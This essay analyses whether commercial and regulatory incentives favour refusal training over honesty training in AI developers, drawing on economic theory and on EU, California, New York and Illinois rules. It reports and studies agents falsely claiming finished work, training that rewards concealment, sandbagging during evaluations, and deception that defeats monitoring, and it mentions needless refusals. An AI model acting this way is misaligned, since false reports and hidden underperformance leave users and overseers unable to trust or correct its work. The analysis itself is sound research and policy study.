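# Do Commercial and Regulatory Incentives Favor Refusal Work over Honesty Training?

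## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that build large AI models have to decide where to direct their safety work. The incentive claim holds that demand from regulators, the press and customers steers these companies toward refusals, safeguards against misuse and tests of dangerous capabilities, and away from training models to be honest. According to the claim, honesty training gets less effort because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has made its models honest.

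Two cases show the contrast between refusal and honesty. In the first, someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot declines. In the second, a programmer asks a coding agent (a model that edits and runs software over many steps by itself) to convert a large program to a new design. The agent converts half of the program, skips the harder half and reports that the job is finished.

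If the chatbot had answered, the person asking would have known within seconds. A journalist or a government tester could type the same request and publish the reply, and most readers would see at once that the developer had failed, even if only a chemist could judge whether the recipe works. The agent's failure is in code that few people read. The programmer may find it the same afternoon, or months later when something breaks, and may then mistake it for an ordinary bug. The developer's only record of it may be a transcript that ends in apparent success. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes such failures in daily use.

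### What each kind of work involves

Refusal training starts from a written policy on what the model must decline. Staff gather requests that the policy forbids, along with harmless ones that look similar, so that the model does not learn to refuse harmless questions, such as those from a chemistry student. Human or automated graders score the model's answers against the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Testers then try to get the model to answer forbidden requests by using rephrasings, role-play and other tricks, and the developer trains the model on the attempts that succeed. The developer can then report the share of forbidden requests that the model declined.

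Misuse safeguards are a wider category that includes refusals, filters that block some prompts and replies, and monitoring that leads staff to suspend accounts.

A capability evaluation tests the limits of what a model can do. Specialists in biology or computer security write the tasks, and engineers may give the model tools or extra training to draw out its best performance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes these tests from evaluations of a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with the abilities it has. FAR.AI, a research organization, explains in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that testing a model before safeguards are added reveals the underlying danger, while testing it afterward shows whether it consistently refuses, including under attack. A model could do well on both tests and still misreport its own work.

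Honesty training matters most where nobody knows the right answers. In experiments at Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, therefore compared ways of making models more honest without using labeled examples from the test situations. Their best training method taught a model to answer honestly when prompts unrelated to those situations encouraged deception, and relied on the habit carrying over. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training models to admit errors on a simple set of tasks also made them more forthcoming in quite different settings, but adds that "little work exists" on understanding and promoting this kind of spread.

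### Honesty and the things people confuse with it

In this claim, a lie is a statement that the model represents as false, whatever its motive. Wang and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define a lie more narrowly, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, so applying their definition requires some view of what the speaker gains.

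Honesty means saying what the model takes to be true, including about its own actions and even when it would gain by misleading. It differs from accuracy, which means saying what is true. A model that quotes last year's tax rate because its training data ended before the change is honest but inaccurate. Another model might answer every quiz question correctly and still dishonestly claim to have run tests it never ran.

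Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model attaches 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred forecasts and about eighty come true, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration does not measure whether the model would lie about something it was sure of. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, as when a model praises a weak business plan because its author is plainly proud of it. That praise is a lie if the model internally represents the plan as weak, but it may instead be a trained reflex to agree, without any judgment that the plan is weak.

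Researchers can sometimes tell a lie from a mistake by experiment. In one setup, Wang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a Claude model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and asked them again with a hint that the user meant harm. They forced the model to choose an answer and kept the questions it now got wrong. Ignorance does not explain these errors, because the model had already answered the same questions correctly. The setup also shows that refusal and honesty can conflict, which can happen even when models are free to refuse. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that many models gave fake answers to harmful requests instead of refusing.

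A model can become more accurate without becoming more honest, so falling error rates do not show that it is honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that hallucinations (confident false statements, usually made without any motive) have become less common in leading models, while researchers continue to document incidents of strategic dishonesty.

Honesty is hard to define because it depends on what a model believes. The previous edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Evans and colleagues had already proposed setting standards for truthfulness instead, because an examiner can check a statement against the world without determining what the system believes. They also saw a loophole in honesty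 standards, which is that a system rewarded for false statements but checked only for sincerity has an incentive to come to believe them.

*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's stated ideals over their actual habits, is more hopeful. It proposes putting the same question in many adversarial framings to see whether the model's expressed confidence tracks its own internal probabilities or the user's approval. Its definition of honesty also rules out "strategically incomplete" answers. This matters for the coding agent because an agent can mention a skipped step in a list of limitations, in words that hide what it skipped, without writing a false sentence. The Redwood Research post records no cases of Anthropic's models lying in a direct and obviously intentional way, but it calls their reports on very hard tasks extremely misleading.

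### How training can give a model a reason to mislead

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. When an automatic test can check the work, the score reflects its quality fairly closely. On a hard-to-check task, where even an expert cannot quickly judge the quality of the work, the grader sees mostly the model's write-up.

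Suppose a hypothetical grader gives 10 points for a report of complete work, 6 for an honest report that half is missing, and 0 for a false report of completion that it catches. If it catches false reports with probability p, a false report earns 10(1 − p) points on average. When p is below 0.4, this is more than the 6 points for honesty, so repeated training with this grader favors concealment even if the model never plans to deceive anyone. A developer can counter this by catching more false reports or giving more points for admissions, but both take expert time. The Redwood Research post offers a similar diagnosis. Its author tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where failure would show and not disclosing that they had done so.

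Human ratings can have a similar effect when raters prefer agreement. *Position* argues that users say they value honesty but reward the opposite with their approval in the moment, so progress on honesty has come despite the preference signal. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deceptive behavior in software work, offers some indirect evidence on the pressure to please. When its researchers told models to stay honest and allowed them to refuse unreasonable requests, the rates of the two kinds of deception they measured fell from 63 to 18 percent and from 79 to 40 percent, though a good deal of deception remained. The researchers suggest that models may deceive partly because they put fulfilling the request first. If so, some of the remedy is itself a kind of refusal, and the line between refusal work and honesty work is less clear than the incentive claim implies.

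### Four propositions

The incentive claim packs together several statements that could be true or false separately.

1. Developers' effort is skewed toward refusals, misuse safeguards and capability evaluations. Unequal spending would not establish this, since some problems need more money than others. The comparison has to be with what the risks would warrant.
2. Outside demand causes the skew. Evidence that developers set the same priorities where no regulator, reporter or customer was looking would count against it.
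3. Honesty is harder to demonstrate than refusal or capability. A cheap test of honesty that outsiders could run and trust would undercut this.
4. Changing the demand would move the effort. This could fail even if the other propositions hold, for instance if a new rule led developers to train for the honesty test and nothing more.

The claim depends mostly on its causal step. A critic can accept that honesty gets little attention and is hard to show, but deny that it gets little attention because it is hard to show.

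### Who has advanced the claim

The claim is more an informal view than a published thesis. *The missing column*, a newsletter essay, comes closest to stating it, arguing that tests of honesty and scheming exist but "they're just not where the competitive pressure lives." The essay's example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. The headline table compared the model with rivals from OpenAI and Google on coding and tool-use benchmarks, while a chart of alignment results further down compared Anthropic's models only with one another. One product announcement is weak evidence, and it shows what companies advertise, which may differ from what they work on.

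Wei Dai (2025) argues more generally in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a release while a "legible" safety problem, meaning one they can understand, looks unsolved. Illegible problems do not hold up a release, and researchers and funders tend to neglect them too. Dai does not name honesty as an example, so applying the argument to honesty extends it. One reader replied that leaders ignore legible problems as well, citing the Pentagon's announcement of a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler".

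The closest published study of these incentives is by Delaney and colleagues, who reviewed safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found few on honesty. For each area of research, they asked whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of the product gave companies a reason to pursue it. Their answer on regulation fits the incentive claim, because governments increasingly require safety evaluations, while rules that guarantee honest reporting "seem unlikely in the near future". They thought the other two motives favor honesty, because an honest model earns trust and is more dependable for critical tasks. Their list of areas likely to stay neglected without outside funding did not include honesty, but did include research on deliberately misaligned models, safety among interacting AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. The study therefore supports one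 part of the claim and gives some reason to doubt its conclusion, though it dates from 2024, when companies relied much less on agents to report on their own long tasks.

### Rival explanations

Honesty research may simply be harder, which is different from being harder to demonstrate. A developer could measure its model's dishonesty precisely and still not know how to remove it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty mathematically. In one of its examples, a model reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind, and must also answer questions about sunshine, which nobody recorded. An honest model would give its best guess about the sunshine, but a different model could give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. The two may give the same answers, and so earn the same scores, on every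 question the developers can mark. Training on those scores could then produce either model. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

The words "with certainty" limit the result, so such training may still work often. The result also does not cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Wang and colleagues tested training methods in five settings where models tended to lie. The best method raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent. About a third of the answers were still dishonest, but this much improvement from a fairly simple intervention is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers hold back because nothing works.

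Another explanation is that misuse is more urgent. Help with a weapon could kill many people, which cannot be undone, whereas a false report of finished work usually takes someone a day to fix. A developer might therefore choose the same priorities based only on its own judgment of the danger, without the outside pressure described in the incentive claim. This argument weakens as people give agents work that nobody will check closely. The Redwood Research post gives the example of safety research, where a misleading result could lead a company to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

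Commercial incentives may already favor honesty. Customers who catch an agent falsely claiming to have finished a task have a reason to complain or switch, which gives the developer a reason to fix the fault even without regulation. The April 2026 Redwood Research post estimates a chance of about 70 percent that the misbehavior it describes will be greatly reduced within a year. It expects the versions that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly by default, but is "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest.

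## Why effort follows what can be measured, in economic theory

Economists worked out a version of the incentive claim's causal step well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills tested on standardized exams. The incentive claim puts an AI developer in the teacher's position, and regulators, the press and customers in the employer's.

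### A developer with two tasks

Suppose that a developer puts an amount of effort r into refusals and an amount h into honesty. Each unit of refusal work earns the developer a, which includes everything it gains from the work, such as a contract won or a bad headline avoided. Each unit of honesty work earns b. The cost of doing both is

½(r² + h²) + g·r·h

The squared terms make each further unit of work cost more than the last. When the number g is positive, more work on one task raises the cost of work on the other, and economists call the tasks substitutes. When g is negative, more work on one lowers the cost of the other, and the tasks are complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the same definitions in a review of multitask models.

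The developer chooses r and h to make a·r + b·h, minus the cost, as large as possible. It keeps adding refusal work until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. That unit costs r + g·h, and the next unit of honesty work costs h + g·r, so at the best choice

a = r + g·h

b = h + g·r

Substituting b − g·r for h in the first equation and solving for r gives the first formula below. The same steps give the second.

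r = (a − g·b) / (1 − g²)

h = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

The formulas hold for g between −1 and 1. If one of them gives a negative number, the developer does none of that work.

| g | a | b | Refusal effort r | Honesty effort h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
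| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When g is 0, effort matches the rewards. When g is 0.5, the same rewards produce seven times as much refusal work as honesty work, although the reward for refusals is only two-thirds higher. Raising the reward for refusals to 1.2 then ends honesty work, even though the reward for honesty hasn't changed. Honesty work continues only while b is greater than g·a. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.8 instead triples honesty effort and reduces refusal work relatively little.

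The incentive claim reverses in the last two rows, where g is −0.5. The original rewards produce 1.47 units of honesty work, more than twice as much as when the tasks do not interact, and a higher reward for refusals raises that to 1.60. The same outside pressure can therefore reduce or increase honesty work, depending on the sign of g.

Measurement affects the rewards in the model. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, the principal sees the agent's effort mixed with random noise and can pay only for what it sees. A noisier measure makes the agent's pay riskier, and the agent wants compensation for that risk, so the principal does best to tie less pay to the measure. A large company may care less about this kind of risk than a salaried worker does. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that the same formula can arise when the agent can manipulate the measure at some cost. That fits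 a developer better, since a developer could train a model to pass a particular honesty test without making it honest elsewhere. If honesty is in fact harder to measure, which is an empirical question, b would be lower than a under either explanation, even if the public valued both kinds of work equally.

### Whether refusal work and honesty work compete

The case for a positive g is easiest to see over a few months. A developer has a limited number of researchers who know how to train large models, a fixed amount of computing time before a release, and few experts who can grade difficult answers. An expert who spends a week writing and grading weapons questions can't spend that week finding out whether an agent finished its work. The two kinds of training can also conflict, as in the experiments where models gave fake answers to harmful requests instead of refusing.

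There are also reasons to expect g to be negative. Software that runs a model through thousands of adversarial prompts can check for false statements as well as prohibited instructions. Staff who read transcripts for signs of misuse may notice that an agent claimed to have run tests it never ran. Methods for detecting what a model internally represents could help with both problems. Letting models refuse unreasonable requests may also reduce deception, as the tests on software agents suggested.

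An argument that refusals and honesty "go together" bears on g only if doing one lowers the developer's cost of doing the other. A model that is both honest and careful about misuse might be worth much more to the public than a model with just one of these qualities. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such complementarity in benefits does not enter the formula for the best rewards in the way that complementarity in the agent's costs does.

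The value of g could also change over time. A company can't easily add staff or computing power before its next release, but over several years it can hire people and build shared tools. Refusal work and honesty training might therefore be substitutes in the short run and complements later.

### When nobody can measure one of the tasks

If a regulator can measure refusals perfectly but cannot measure honesty, it can reward only refusals. The developer may still do some honesty work, because its staff care about it or because it improves the product. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it.

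With a positive g, raising the reward for refusals has a hidden cost, because each extra unit of refusal work displaces g units of honesty work. Let V be the value to the regulator of one more unit of refusal work, and W the value of one more unit of honesty work. Applied to this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task is

a = V − g·W

If V and W are both 1 and g is 0.5, the best reward for refusals is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not interact. If the developer's own motives for honesty are worth 0.6 to it, cutting the refusal reward a from 1 to 0.5 raises honesty effort from 0.13 to 0.47 and lowers refusal effort from 0.93 to 0.27. If g is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, so the regulator should set the reward above the value of the refusals themselves. The best reward can even be zero or negative for a valuable task that the regulator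 measures perfectly. When the measure of refusals is noisy, the best reward shrinks further toward zero.

The formula may not suit a regulator, because it counts the agent's costs as well as the principal's benefits, and only an employer has to cover those costs in the end. A regulator that gave no weight to the developer's costs would keep pushing for refusals as long as they were worth more than the honesty work they displaced, which is the condition that V is greater than g·W. The formula also assumes that some honesty work remains to be displaced. If V were 4 and W were 1 in the example above, the best policy would be to set a at 4, and honesty work would stop. People who think that preventing misuse is far more urgent can therefore accept the multitask model and still defend the present priorities.

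Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is at the other extreme. They describe a home contractor whose attention to detail is impossible to measure, while everyone can see whether the job is done on time. Effort on one is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort to speed. The result depends on attention to detail being essential, so that a punctual job done carelessly is worth nothing. That assumption fits AI safety poorly, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent protects people even if it lies about its code.

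*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly argues that it may be right to leave an easily measured outcome out of the rewards used to train AI systems if other important outcomes cannot be rewarded. One of its examples, taken from earlier work in economics, is about honesty. A repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The shop can count repairs but cannot easily tell whether a diagnosis was sound.

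Weakening the reward for refusals is one option. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also restrict what the agent does, and that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to judge. A regulator that cannot score honesty might still forbid a training practice known to encourage concealment. They also find that it can be best to split the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong rewards and another the hard-to-measure tasks with weaker ones. A developer could similarly set up an honesty team with its own staff and computing time, and a budget that did not depend on test scores. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that tasks cannot always be separated, and here both teams would be training the same model.

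Nursing homes in the United States provide a partial test of the theory. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after a federal program required public report cards on nursing home quality, scores improved on the dimensions the cards covered and worsened on those they left out. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they shifted effort between dimensions. But *Does Information Matter*, which used the staggered introduction of the same report cards across states, found that the cards were generally unrelated to quality or consumer demand, although homes facing more competition improved more. Together, the two results do not establish that displacement always happens, even in an industry where researchers can compare thousands of similar firms.

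### The same problem inside training

Developers are also principals, because they must reward their own models for work they can only partly check. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 theory to this relationship. In their setup, a piece of work has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI system divides limited effort among them all. The system weights each quality by a mix of its true value to the developer and its value in the evaluation. Qualities outside the evaluation get weight only from their true value, so the system puts too little effort into them.

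Their argument about agents is the most relevant to honesty. Each tool an agent can use adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check, and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer that only doubled its spending on evaluation each time it doubled the number of tools would fall steadily behind. The coding agent that reports a half-finished conversion as complete can go undetected because of this kind of gap in evaluation.

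Wang and Huang present the result as following from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny. The proof also assumes that the system behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of qualities, which they say researchers can test. Their basic model fixes the total effort, so the qualities compete by assumption. Still, if they are roughly right about agents, honesty work is becoming more expensive for reasons that have little to do with regulators or the press, and a developer could fall behind on honesty even if it very much wanted to improve it.

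### Qualities that buyers cannot judge

Customers might correct some of this by paying for honest models, but that is harder when they cannot tell which models are honest. Economists distinguish goods that buyers can inspect before purchase, such as clothes, from goods that they can judge only after use, such as wine. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), the core of the problem is that the seller knows more than the customer, often even after the customer has paid for and received the service.

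The term has two meanings in the literature. In the first, buyers do not know what they need, as when a driver hears a strange noise from the engine. In the second, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food. Honesty in an AI model is closer to the second meaning. The programmer knows that she wants a truthful report, but a truthful report and a false one can look the same.

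*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to ask your mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car, which shows that the mechanic did replace something. The survey finds that markets for credence goods can prevent fraud under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike and stay with one expert for both diagnosis and repair, and either they can verify what the expert did or the expert is liable for inadequate work. For AI agents, the equivalent of the old part is a complete log of the agent's actions, which helps only customers with the time and skill to read it.

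*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested this theory in a simulated market with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether each buyer needed a high-quality or a low-quality product, then chose what to supply and what to charge. The experiment varied whether sellers were liable for supplying enough quality and whether buyers could verify what they had received, recognize sellers they had dealt with before, or choose among sellers. The theory predicted that either liability or verification would be enough to make the market efficient, but liability was crucial and verification had at most a minor effect. Reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little quality.

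If honesty is a credence good, this suggests that competition among developers will not do much to raise b. But the result may not carry over fully to AI models. The experiment used the first meaning of the term, under which buyers at least find out whether their problem has been solved. Its buyers could also learn only from their own dealings with a seller, while people who use AI models complain about them in public. Dulleck and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on goods that buyers can judge after use, where reputation did improve efficiency and competition improved it further. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends largely on how often users discover false reports. If the programmer usually finds the missing half of the conversion the same afternoon, honesty is more like wine than organic food, and developers have a commercial reason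 to provide it. However, customers may not notice everything they could, or pay for it.

### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

Even when a customer notices a lie, the company's rivals may not gain from it. If one company's model cannot solve a problem, a rival can win the customer by showing that its own model can. It is harder for a rival to prove that its model would not have deceived the customer, because serious failures are rare and a few weeks without one is weak evidence. The customer may instead use AI agents less in general, which would hurt the whole industry.

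Suppose four equal companies share a market, and a scandal about dishonest agents would cost the industry $100 million. If customers blame all four equally, the company responsible loses $25 million. It would therefore pay up to $25 million to prevent the scandal, although prevention is worth $100 million to the industry. By this argument, each company invests too little in safety. Each also has a reason to share its safety research with rivals, since it gains when they avoid failures.

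Whether incentives favor refusals over honesty depends on how easily people can assign blame and compare companies on each. Shared damage does not automatically favor refusals, because an attack planned with a chatbot's help could bring restrictions on every developer, which would make each company's reward for preventing misuse too small as well. Anyone can try the same forbidden prompt on several companies' models. A similar test shows which models refuse harmless requests, so a company can win customers directly by avoiding needless refusals. On this account, honesty is at a disadvantage to the extent that customers cannot make such comparisons. A public scandal about one named company's agents would reduce that disadvantage.

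Over time, a may also rise relative to b. If companies invest in safety mainly after visible failures, each embarrassing screenshot raises a, but an undiscovered lie leaves b unchanged. Hiding the signs of dishonesty without removing the cause would even reduce the pressure to fix it.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a related problem, in which companies race to dominate a field and can move faster by skipping safety precautions. In the model, if skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies tend to skip them when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, although all would be better off taking them. The model assumes that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, so harm to bystanders would worsen this conflict between individual and collective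 interest. Punishing unsafe companies can help, but it can also slow innovation too much. Han and colleagues do not find this problem with rewards for safe conduct in several of the scenarios they studied. The companies in the model choose only between "safe" and "unsafe", but a real regulator has to decide what counts as evidence of safety, and the multitask problem would arise again if that evidence consisted of refusal rates.

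### What theory cannot settle

Theory does not supply the values of a, b and g for any real developer. Companies do not publish what they expect to gain from a higher refusal rate or a more honest agent, and they probably do not know precisely themselves. The values probably also differ between companies. A company that sells coding agents to businesses may have a higher b than one that runs a free chatbot, and a company with few safety researchers may face a higher g.

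If demand for refusals rises, honesty work should fall if g is positive and rise if g is negative, so researchers could in principle learn the sign of g from such a change. The test would need a change that affected a but not b, in a period when safety budgets were otherwise stable, and budgets for AI development have not been stable. If a and b both double, the model predicts twice as much honesty work whatever the value of g, so a developer could publish more honesty research every year while its refusal work was still crowding some of it out.

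## What laws and codes ask developers to show

Laws and codes make the rewards in the economic model specific by setting out what a developer must show and what it risks if it fails. Some require a company to tell the truth about its models, while others concern whether the models themselves mislead people. A company can be honest about a model that deceives users, for example by publishing accurate figures on how often the deception occurs.

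### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to meet those duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on large-scale risks. Companies choose whether to sign, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The chapter's drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

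Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

Two of these risks involve deception. The chapter lists it as one possible cause of loss of control, and counts a greater ability to deceive toward harmful manipulation. The coding agent that reports a half-finished conversion as complete fits neither description well, because it has misled one programmer about one job and she can still turn it off.

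The chapter's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition does not depend on what the model takes to be true, so it avoids the main difficulty in defining honesty. It covers misleading reports that contain no false sentence. But it also covers a model that is merely out of date, so an official who applied it literally would be measuring honesty and accuracy together.

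An appendix lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The propensities include manipulating or deceiving, hallucinating or obscuring sources, and performing unreliably. Developers have to consider this list when they work out which risks a model poses, but they do not have to test for every item.

Propensities matter less when a developer decides whether to release a model. Under Measure 4.1, developers must divide each of the four risks into tiers and use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". For other risks, a developer can choose a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but not for loss of control. A developer could therefore set a tier for models that can do a month of AI research unaided, without setting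 any limit on how often a model misreports the results.

The chapter's examples of safety measures also favor work on misuse. They include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users. The example closest to honesty is removing training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written reasoning steps that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Honesty training could still count, because the list is illustrative and one entry covers any change to a model's behavior for safety. Whatever measures a developer chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), which developers already use to test refusals.

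Before a model goes on sale, its developer must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such developers. Measure 7.1 requires the report to set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, its standing instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. A developer that wants an honest model would presumably include honesty among the principles, but refusals are the only behavior for which the report must include a separate list.

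Other parts of the report could expose dishonesty, however. The developer must describe the model's propensities and include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If it has tested for deception in connection with loss of control, officials will see some of the transcripts as well as the score. After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model and to any written reasoning it produces. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

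The most specific requirement concerning honesty is in the rules for evaluations. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This is meant to protect capability evaluations, which would be worthless if a dangerous model could pass as harmless. A developer can respond by training the model further to draw out its full performance, which might make the measurement reliable without making the model more candid with users.

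Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Two months is too short to show how officials will treat the optional parts of the code. The chapter's chairs warned that the AI Office needed far more technical staff and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. A shortage of experts would probably affect oversight of honesty more than oversight of refusals, because officials can easily check whether a report lists forbidden topics but need expertise to judge whether a deception test is good.

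### Deception as a reportable incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act is built around "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

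- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The theft category includes theft by false pretense, so a model that obtained a billion dollars by lying would qualify. Ordinary false reports to customers fall far short of qualifying.

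Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, and they can do so in a system card.

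Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such an incident counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not define "deceptive techniques".

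If the programmer with the half-finished software conversion works for a bank, the agent's developer has nothing to report under this provision, because the agent deceived a customer rather than its developer. That remains true no matter how often the same thing happens at other banks. If she works for the developer, the agent has deceived its developer, but its false report about the conversion does not obviously subvert any controls and does not make a catastrophe more likely.

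A harder case would be an agent that the developer uses to check logs for signs that other models are misbehaving. Suppose the agent claims to have read logs that it skipped, and those logs concern a model capable of serious cyberattacks. The agent's false statement has then caused the developer's monitoring to fail, and the increase in risk might be material. A lawyer could still argue that using deception "to subvert" monitoring requires something like a purpose, and that the agent had only picked up a habit of cutting corners. Whether the incident is reportable could therefore depend on whether the agent had such a purpose, which the developer may not be able to establish.

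The exemption for evaluations is reasonable, because without it a developer that built a test to provoke deception would have to report itself whenever the test worked. But it also makes the duty to report depend on what the developer notices in ordinary use. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that monitors its models less will find fewer incidents to report.

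New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of an incident, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its 72-hour reporting deadline can also start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for developers to avoid reporting by putting off a conclusion, but it doesn't require them to look for incidents. DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident. That is difficult with dishonest agents, whose false reports can look like ordinary faults. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act and could use it to clarify what counts as deception.

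Despite these limits, deception is the only kind of incident that the California act requires developers to report before anyone is hurt. The other three kinds all require that harm has already occurred, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories in this way to answer the bill's opponents. They did not add a harm requirement to the deception category. The European code's reporting deadlines, by contrast, apply to deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights, so deception that leads to none of these has no reporting deadline.

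California also requires large developers to consider the risks of using their models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". These assessments are where a company would be most likely to discuss whether its models are honest with its own staff. Developers send summaries of the assessments to the state every three months, but the public does not see them. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure. The state may therefore get some evidence on honesty that creates no pressure from customers or the press.

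Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, whose definitions of catastrophic risk are the same in substance.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
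| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

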